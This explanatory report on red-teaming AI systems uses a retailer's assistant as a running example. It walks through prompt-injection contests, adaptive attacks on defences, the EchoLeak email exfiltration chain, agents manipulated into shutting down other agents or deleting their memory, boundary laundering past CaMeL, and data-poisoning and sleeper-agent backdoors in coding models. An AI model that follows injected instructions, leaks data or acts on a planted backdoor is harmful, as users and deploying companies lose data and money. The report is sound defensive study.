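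The true rate may well be zero, but if it is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 similar attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 clean attempts, the upper limit on the rate falls to 0.1%, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts at that rate still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did, and real attackers may make far more.

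A fix is much easier to confirm in software. After the retailer updates its photograph program, one or two failed attempts with the old image file are enough to show that the file no longer works. The chat message, by contrast, would have about a 36% chance of failing twenty times in a row even if the assistant hadn't changed and the message still worked 5% of the time.

### Two public contests

The contest that produced the 3.4% is the largest source of such rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people attacked agents in 44 simulated workplaces with simulated tools. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a customer identified to the agent as 14 years old. AI judges decided most cases, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

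Contestants got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for chat attacks and 36.8% for prompt injections. The retailer therefore has reason to spend more of the three weeks on the help articles and customers' photographs than on the chat window.

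These percentages average 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4% that comes from dividing all successes by all attempts. Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing what each was divided by.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attempt made the model break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the share approached 100% for most models, including some the contestants had never attacked.

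The successor, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Attackers had to plant text that made the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user. For example, an agent sorting someone's mail might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

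The task and most of the models had changed, so the lower rates aren't evidence that agents became safer in a year. The contestants also had the unusual advantage of seeing the conversation up to that point and knowing exactly which action the agent had to take, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. But vulnerability looks more widespread when the results are broken down by scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but contestants found at least one that worked in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in all 37.

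Neither contest found that more capable models were reliably harder to attack, so the retailer can't assume that paying for a more capable model will make the refund tool safer.

### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. Both assumptions are often wrong; one makes the formula's estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

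An average success rate usually mixes easy targets with hard ones, so the formula for independent attempts can overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed by the fortieth, but the actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would explain this. For example, if attacks always failed on two tasks in ten and each attempt on the other eight had a 22% chance of success, the average for a single attempt would be about 18%, and the total success rate could not exceed 80%.

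The attack success rate understates the danger when attackers learn which attacks work. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, and many failed. But at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were the most robust in the contest. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore mainly reflects how rarely contestants found a working attack. An attacker who already has one may succeed closer to 50% of the time, and at that rate, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

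An attack that works on one model can also work on others. One contestant wrote a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. Slightly modified versions of it made up 63 of the successful attacks that the organisers analysed, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. If the retailer uses a second company's model to check the first one's refunds, it shouldn't estimate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because the same attack may beat both.

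The retailer has some control over *n*. If it suspends an account after five odd refund requests, the column for 1,000 attempts matters less until the fraudster opens more accounts.

### Attacks that adjust to the defence

A static attack, such as a prompt from a published list, stays the same whatever defence it meets. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. If a retailer installs a filter trained on well-known jailbreaks, the filter will do well on a static test that uses those same jailbreaks. But a fraudster whose message is blocked will reword it as a routine note about returns procedure, which the static test doesn't cover.

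In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks all repeatedly proposed inputs, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the most promising ones to write better ones. One version used gradients, which the researchers found unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can shift the reply unpredictably. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks worked. A third used a language model to turn successful prompts into new ones. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

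For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives one example of each type of defence.

| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95%; static attacks were as low as 1% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 96%; static attacks reached 2% |
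| A separate filter | PIGuard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71%; three other filters exceeded 90% |
| A hidden check | MELON, which runs the model again on a harmless task and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

In a selection of scenarios where the researchers compared automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

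Nasr and colleagues followed a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. They deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program could see the filter's confidence score, which a customer typing into a chat page can't. The results are strong evidence that these 12 defences don't meet that standard and that the original tests were too easy, but they don't show how often a refund fraudster would succeed against a retailer. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

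The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the programs that usually judge success are also models. An automated attacker scored by such a model may find text that the model counts as a success even though it does no harm.

### Rates for current models

The gap between static and adaptive attacks persists in the 2026 models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated jailbreak attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The first version of the study, by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), found that static tricks such as ciphers and role-play worked in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote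 the prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewriting gained little, which is another way attempts aren't independent.

A team that tests one of these models with an old list of jailbreaks will therefore find that almost all of them fail, but will learn very little about how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, has the most detailed recent figures on prompt injection. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its contests, and the card reports the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

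| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest failure rate among other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly when operating a computer through its screen, where its rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Fable 5's rate rose from 0.6% on a single attempt to 6.5% after 15. Independent attempts would have reached about 8.6%, so these figures also fit a mixture.

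These are very good results, but the attacks were static. Contestants had written them against other models, and Gray Swan kept those that transferred well. Anthropic makes the comparison fairer by leaving out the models that contestants attacked directly, since models usually do worse against attacks made for them. Someone who attacked Fable 5.1 directly would probably have a success rate above 1.0%.

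The results also depend on how the test was set up. In 23% of the runs, one of Anthropic's filters passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it would for a customer. According to the card, this did not weaken the defence. The rates for the two models were similar, but they rest on only one successful attack against Opus 4.8 and four against Fable 5.1. The other developers' models may or may not have had additional safeguards switched on.

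Adaptive attacks on current models don't always succeed as often as those Nasr and colleagues recorded. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate for adaptive prompt injection against coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. But success rates depend heavily on the task. Opus 4.6, which was so often compromised when it worked through a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The retailer should therefore look for figures from an assistant that reads customers' messages and pays out money. If there are none, its red team will have to produce them.

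The team also has to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within ten weeks, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). When a supplier updates a photo program, an engineer can compare the old code with the new and see whether the faulty line has changed. Nobody can do this with two sets of model weights, so the team has to send the chat message another few hundred times.

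## How does an attack travel through the systems around the model?

The retailer owns very little of what its assistant depends on. An outside developer runs the model, a courier runs the delivery tracking, a payment company sends the refunds, and an agency writes the help articles. Any of them can change its part without asking the retailer. This is a system of systems, meaning one whose parts have separate owners who run and change them independently.

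Each part can pass its own tests while the whole system is insecure, because the testers of each part make assumptions about the neighbouring parts. For example, the courier might let customers attach a note to a delivery, such as a request to leave the parcel next door. The courier's testers confirm that nobody can use the note to run code on their servers, and assume that only drivers will read it. The payment company's testers confirm that only the retailer can request a refund, and assume that the retailer has approved any refund it requests. Then a fraudster writes a note saying that the goods came back damaged and the assistant should refund them in full. The assistant looks up the delivery, reads the note and calls the refund tool, and the payment company pays the refund even though both companies tested their own parts correctly.

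The timing of a test matters too. If the courier introduced these notes in March, a red team that finished in February could not have found the problem. Sinha and colleagues expect vulnerabilities in complex AI systems to come more often from such dependencies between the model and other software than from the model alone.

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) divide the attack surface of an AI-enabled system into the learned model, the data, the software frameworks, the run-time environment and the hardware. They also point out that network intruders have traditionally wanted more permissions or data to steal, but attackers of an AI component may instead want to slow it down, make it less accurate or flood it with false alarms. At the retailer, a flood of plausible false claims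 could overwhelm the employee who approves large refunds.

Some of the flaws in the survey are in the connections between models and other software. LangChain, a framework for building these connections, had a component for arithmetic that ran the model's output as Python code. An attacker who could influence the output could therefore run any code on the machine hosting LangChain.

### One stream of text

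When a customer asks where a sofa is, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's rules, the retailer's instructions, the customer's question, the order record and the courier's note. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of text. The software can label each piece, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and training has taught the model to treat labelled text differently most of the time, but not always.

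Prompt injection exploits this. If the courier's note contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" for this reason. Training can make successful injections much rarer, as the figures for Fable 5.1 showed, but it doesn't create a separate channel for instructions.

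The fraudster has no access to the refund tool, but the assistant does. Anyone who can write something the model reads may be able to use the model's permissions. A red team should therefore list every source of text that reaches the assistant, who can write to each source, and which tools the assistant can use after reading it. At the retailer, the list would include customers, the courier's customers, the agency, and anyone who can get a photograph into a complaint.

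### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email employees. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, showed Microsoft that an attacker could steal data through Copilot with one email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

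The long email had many sections, with headings on subjects such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and each section repeated the same malicious instructions. This made Copilot's search likely to find the email when an employee asked about one of these subjects. The researchers worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got the email past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

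Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search placed the email in the model's prompt alongside private documents. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. If anything requested that address, the server would record the information.

Copilot normally removed outside links from replies, but it missed a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser blocked the image at first because Copilot's page could load images only from a list of sites, which included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. One of those services, part of Teams, would fetch any outside address included in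 a request, so the researchers sent the secret through it. The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of its answer.

| Step | Boundary crossed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes the injection filter | From outside the company to Copilot's sources | The filter's owner, by recognising the instructions |
| Copilot retrieves the email | From untrusted mail to a prompt containing private data | The search's owner, by leaving out outside mail unless the user asks for it |
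| The model writes the secret into an address | From private data to the reply | The model's developer, by training it to ignore such instructions |
| The link survives the output filter | From the reply to the employee's screen | The output filter's owner, by covering every link notation |
| The browser loads the image | From the screen to the network | The page's owner, by not loading images automatically |
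| Teams fetches the address | From Microsoft's services to the attacker | The Teams service's owner, by refusing to fetch arbitrary addresses |

A fix at any of these steps would have stopped the automatic attack, but a fix at either of the last two would not have stopped the version with a clickable link. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes many of the same measures, but it relies on public accounts and doesn't test the measures.

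Someone testing the model alone might have found that it followed instructions in an email, but would have seen only a reply with an odd image link. Without knowing about the browser and the Teams service, they couldn't have told that the link would leak anything. Someone testing Teams alone would have seen a preview feature fetch a web page, as its designers intended.

The repair was unusually easy because Microsoft ran nearly all the parts. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known exploitation. The retailer, by contrast, would have to persuade several other companies to act. Organizations can also disagree about how serious such a chain is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave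 it 7.5.

Ravia is a little generous in calling EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind that criminals could have used. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot exploit from February 2024 that also began with an email and hid stolen data in a link, although the user had to click the link. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks on a dozen other products. Those products all had what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, so checking for all three is a good first step for the retailer's red team.

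Data may also leave by a route the victim can't see. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes another attack, ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's web address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request could be missing from both the user's browser records and the employer's network records. If so, a cyber red team checking whether the employer noticed the attack would have been testing defenders who had no record of the request.

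### Memory and messages

An injected instruction usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves it. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their own virtual machines and edit their operating instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents.

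One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including Agents' Security Test Day, when Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After the researcher asked what day it was and suggested checking the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible route to a second target.

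The constitution was harmless when Ash saved the link, so a tester who checked it that day would have found nothing wrong. A test that starts every attempt in a fresh conversation can't find this attack. If the retailer's assistant remembers customers' preferences, the red team should plant something in one conversation and look for its effects a week later.

The agents' defences also failed to carry over between conversations. When a researcher changed their display name to match Ash's owner's, Ash checked the permanent user number and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicious behaviour. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried impersonation and failed before one found this method.

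Many cruder attacks didn't work. One agent refused instructions hidden in base64 and in an image, and resisted more than 14 variations of fake system commands and similar tricks. Messages between agents sometimes helped them resist attacks too. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them, and Mira became more cautious. The two also agreed that an email claiming their owner's Discord account had been stolen was a trick. They were right, but both had relied on asking that same Discord account, so their agreement added little evidence.

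The study shows that these failures can happen but does not report how often. The agents ran on an early-stage open-source framework with far more freedom than a furniture retailer would allow, and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

### Testing the whole sequence

Most tests of agents record only whether the attacker got the final result. TrajRed, a method from *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), also tracks the steps leading to it. It starts with a list of the tool calls an attacker needs. At the retailer, these might be finding an order, reading its delivery address and emailing the address to an outsider. One model writes the injected text, the target agent carries out its normal task, and TrajRed measures how far the agent got through the list. TrajRed uses this partial progress to train the model that writes the attacks, so an attack that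 got the agent to read the address is more useful for training than one the agent ignored.

Zhu and Yang tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant text in the material the agent reads. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. They warn that a weak agent can appear safe because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. A record of each step would help a red team tell whether an agent resisted the attack or followed the injected instruction and then made a mistake.

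Defenders can also use these records. Zhu and Yang built a monitor, TrajGuard, that compares an agent's actions with risky sequences found during red-teaming and intervenes when they are similar. It cut TrajRed's success rate to 0.0% without making the agent less useful. But TrajGuard drew on TrajRed's own attacks, so adaptive attacks may succeed more often.

### SQL injection and the confused deputy

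Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A poorly written website might build a command by taking whatever a visitor types into the name box and pasting it between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a second command can get the database to run the second command too. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

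The two are closely alike up to this point, but nobody has found an equivalent fix inside a language model. The database can store a name without interpreting it, but the assistant has to interpret a complaint to be useful. Reddy and Gujral add that ordinary language has no fixed format to check. The EchoLeak email had no telltale quotation mark, and a human reader could have mistaken its instructions for a normal request.

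The other precedent is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a billing file that its users can't change. A user names the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Ravia similarly compares Copilot's model to a privileged program that a less privileged one uses to reach protected data.

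One traditional remedy is to give the deputy only the permissions of whoever made the request. This works for AI too, and the retailer should do it. When a customer chats with the assistant, the order database should release only that customer's orders, whatever query the model sends. The remedy is harder to apply when one prompt contains text from a customer, a courier and an agency, because the model's reply may depend on all three and the database can't identify whose request it is serving.

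### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

The most convincing defense is to stop relying on the model to spot the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such agents, which the table applies to the retailer.

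| Pattern | Use at the retailer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing an order link, and never reads the results | The assistant can't discuss what the action found |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Outside text can still change the contents of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each complaint and can answer only yes or no | A complaint can get the wrong answer about itself |
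| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | The second model can still return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Outside text can still corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message after turning it into a database query | The message can still influence the query |

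CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's complaints and email the summary to the accounts department. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the email. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the complaints and writes the summary. If a complaint contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the summary may be wrong, but the program has no step that sends anything to a stranger.

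CaMeL also labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it can check these labels against a policy, such as a rule that customers' addresses must never leave the company. This addresses the problem of prompts with several authors, because the permissions stay attached to the data.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to teams of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a different defense, the filter PIGuard, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every static attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

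CaMeL has considerable costs of its own. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on its policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It is also expensive to run:

- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a typical task took about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent.
- *AgentSys* (2026) counted 6.09 million tokens (pieces of text) for CaMeL on AgentDojo, against 2.60 million and 2.37 million for two other system-level defences.
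- *AttriGuard* (2026) found delays between ten and a hundred times or so those of an unprotected agent.

Most of these figures come from papers that propose a competing defence, so they probably don't show CaMeL at its best. But they all agree on the direction of the effect, and a customer asking about a sofa won't wait long for a reply.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the courier's latest email asks, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of every design that separates the two models. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads while working. Such open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s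 attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most for the agent to decide and 13.9% when they specified the task fully.

CaMeL also trusts the person making the request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of the design's gaps. This matters to the retailer because the refund fraudster is a customer typing into the chat window. CaMeL would protect an honest customer from a malicious delivery note, but the refund tool still has to check claims itself.

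Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's tracking too. CaMeL labels a variable as depending on a secret only when the program changes that variable, so a program can leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For example, if a program changes a variable only for customers with a low balance, an unchanged variable reveals that the customer's balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tracking works. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

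### When every agent has its own protection

CaMeL's designers wrote it for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents isn't secure just because each one uses it. They built a team of three with GPT-5.2. A coordinator took the user's request, a second agent read a database of job applicants, and a third could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

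All three agents followed CaMeL's rules. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its message asking the third agent to write to Julie. The third agent treated that message as a request from its user, which CaMeL trusts, and wrote a program to message Julie and email the applicants' details to the attacker.

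Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data. Protecting the agents individually still helps, since it stopped all five trials of a different attack that had to take over the database agent itself. Ordinary attacks seem to exploit the gap seldom, given the 0.2% success rate, but a red team that knows about it can target it directly.

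Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, much like the fix for SQL injection. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models. The experiments left out CaMeL's data policies, so they don't show how many more tasks the agents would fail with those policies on.

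The retailer could adopt multi-CaMeL for all its own agents, but if the courier replaces its tracking page with an agent, the retailer can't make the courier use the same protocol. The red team should then assume that a fraudster may have written anything the courier's agent sends, including what looks like a request from the courier.

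## Can a red team test an AI supply chain?

The courier's messages reach the assistant while it is running, but the retailer also took much from outsiders before any customer used the assistant, and all of this makes up its supply chain. A red team can test how well the retailer would cope if part of that supply chain were malicious. However, the team usually has no right to attack the suppliers, and it could send a model millions of test prompts without finding a backdoor.

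Suppose the retailer also wants its own model to sort complaints by urgency. It downloads a free base model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on old complaints that an agency has labelled. The engineers build on free software packages and write much of their code with an AI agent. They extend the agent with skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for particular tasks, and connectors, which link it to other services.

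| What the retailer takes | How an attacker could tamper with it | What inspection can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish pages that a model developer will collect | Very little, since the retailer never sees the data and nobody can read it all |
| Base model | Train or edit a backdoor into it, then publish it | Sometimes an odd edit to the weights, if the retailer has the weights |
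| Fine-tuning set | Get a job labelling the examples | Crude tampering, since the set is small enough to search |
| Model file | Hide a program in it that runs when someone loads it | Usually the program, but not bad behaviour in the weights |
| Software package | Gain the ability to publish it and upload a bad version | Usually the bad code, if someone examines the published package |
| Skill or connector | Write harmful instructions, or change a page it links to | What the bundle contains today, but not what a link will lead to next month |

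*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds prompt templates to the list, because a tampered template can carry hidden instructions into every agent that uses it. The survey also cites a finding that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the retailer could make its model less safe without any attacker.

### How poisoned data leaves a backdoor

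An attacker can create a backdoor in a language model by choosing a rare phrase and the kind of text that always follows it in the training data. The model learns to connect the two, much as it learns that "Yours" often comes before "sincerely". Because the phrase appears nowhere else, learning this barely changes how the model handles ordinary text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their training text would be an enormous amount to forge. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger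 models were generally trained on more text.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random pieces of words. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

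So few poisoned documents would be hard to find by reading samples. The largest models trained on roughly 155 million documents, assuming the ordinary ones were about as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program could filter out pages of gibberish fairly easily, but an attacker with a subtler aim would write text that looked more normal.

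The retailer has a more direct reason to worry about its fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a free model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and enlarging the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In an earlier study they cite, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. A dishonest employee at the labelling agency could probably write that many in a day.

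These were experiments, and they have important limits. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a theft, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. On the other hand, Microsoft (2026) points to earlier work in which Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on backdoored models and failed to remove the backdoors. (Anthropic had not put those in during the initial training, so the two results don't settle the matter.)

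Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the dataset, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. This is a fair point, but getting text in may not be very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

### Backdoors in coding agents

A backdoored coding agent can run commands on an engineer's computer, which makes it more dangerous than a backdoored chatbot that writes bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attackers can create such an agent by poisoning either a dataset or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. The paper, by Microsoft's security researchers and the AI red team that tested the 100 products, covers post-training, the stage after a model's initial training.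 An engineer could download a poisoned checkpoint of a ready-made coding model, or unknowingly poison a clean model by fine-tuning it on somebody else's examples.

An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, could plant one in a capable agent. Both publications are research into possible attacks, not reports of attacks on real users.

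A researcher at the security vendor AISLE, working alone with one graphics processor, trained several backdoored coding models in between 14 minutes and a few hours each. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, all the code the models wrote for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contained the malicious payload. The models AISLE tested behaved normally on every other task.

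*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data. The researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples to teach a model to use a package called "bs5" instead of the genuine "bs4" when writing programs that collect data from websites. The model used "bs5" 98% of the time. An attacker could then publish a malicious package with that name and wait for people to run the model's code. The altered examples covered many kinds of programming but not collecting data from websites, so a reviewer who checked only examples of that task would have found nothing wrong.

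### Why test prompts miss a backdoor

Calculations based on repeated attempts apply only to inputs like the ones the team tried. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the team learns nothing about what happens when one does.

Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is very short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10^15 possible three-piece triggers, and a team that tried 1,000 a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. A close guess doesn't help much either, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases that were similar to the trigger.

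The alternative is to look for the backdoor in the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that this can't work, because a hidden rule in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. Microsoft's November work seems to contradict this, because the most capable AI agents could spot the neurons Microsoft had edited. Both may be partly right, since editing a handful of neurons can leave values that look out of place, whereas training may spread a backdoor over many weights that look ordinary. Microsoft's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an agent could find every backdoor. It also doesn't help the retailer, which can't see the weights of its rented model.

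### Model files that run code when loaded

A model file should ideally contain only numbers, but many developers have used pickle, a Python format that stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call any function available on the computer, so an engineer who loads a malicious pickle file runs the attacker's code before the model produces any output. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that researchers have found such files on public model sites.

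This flaw is familiar and has a good remedy. The newer safetensors format stores the weights and their labels without any instructions to run, and scanners can check pickle files for dangerous instructions. Cyber red teams already know how to test such protections. They can put a harmless pickle file where the engineers keep their models and see whether anything stops the engineers from loading it. If the file is loaded, it contacts the red team's own server.

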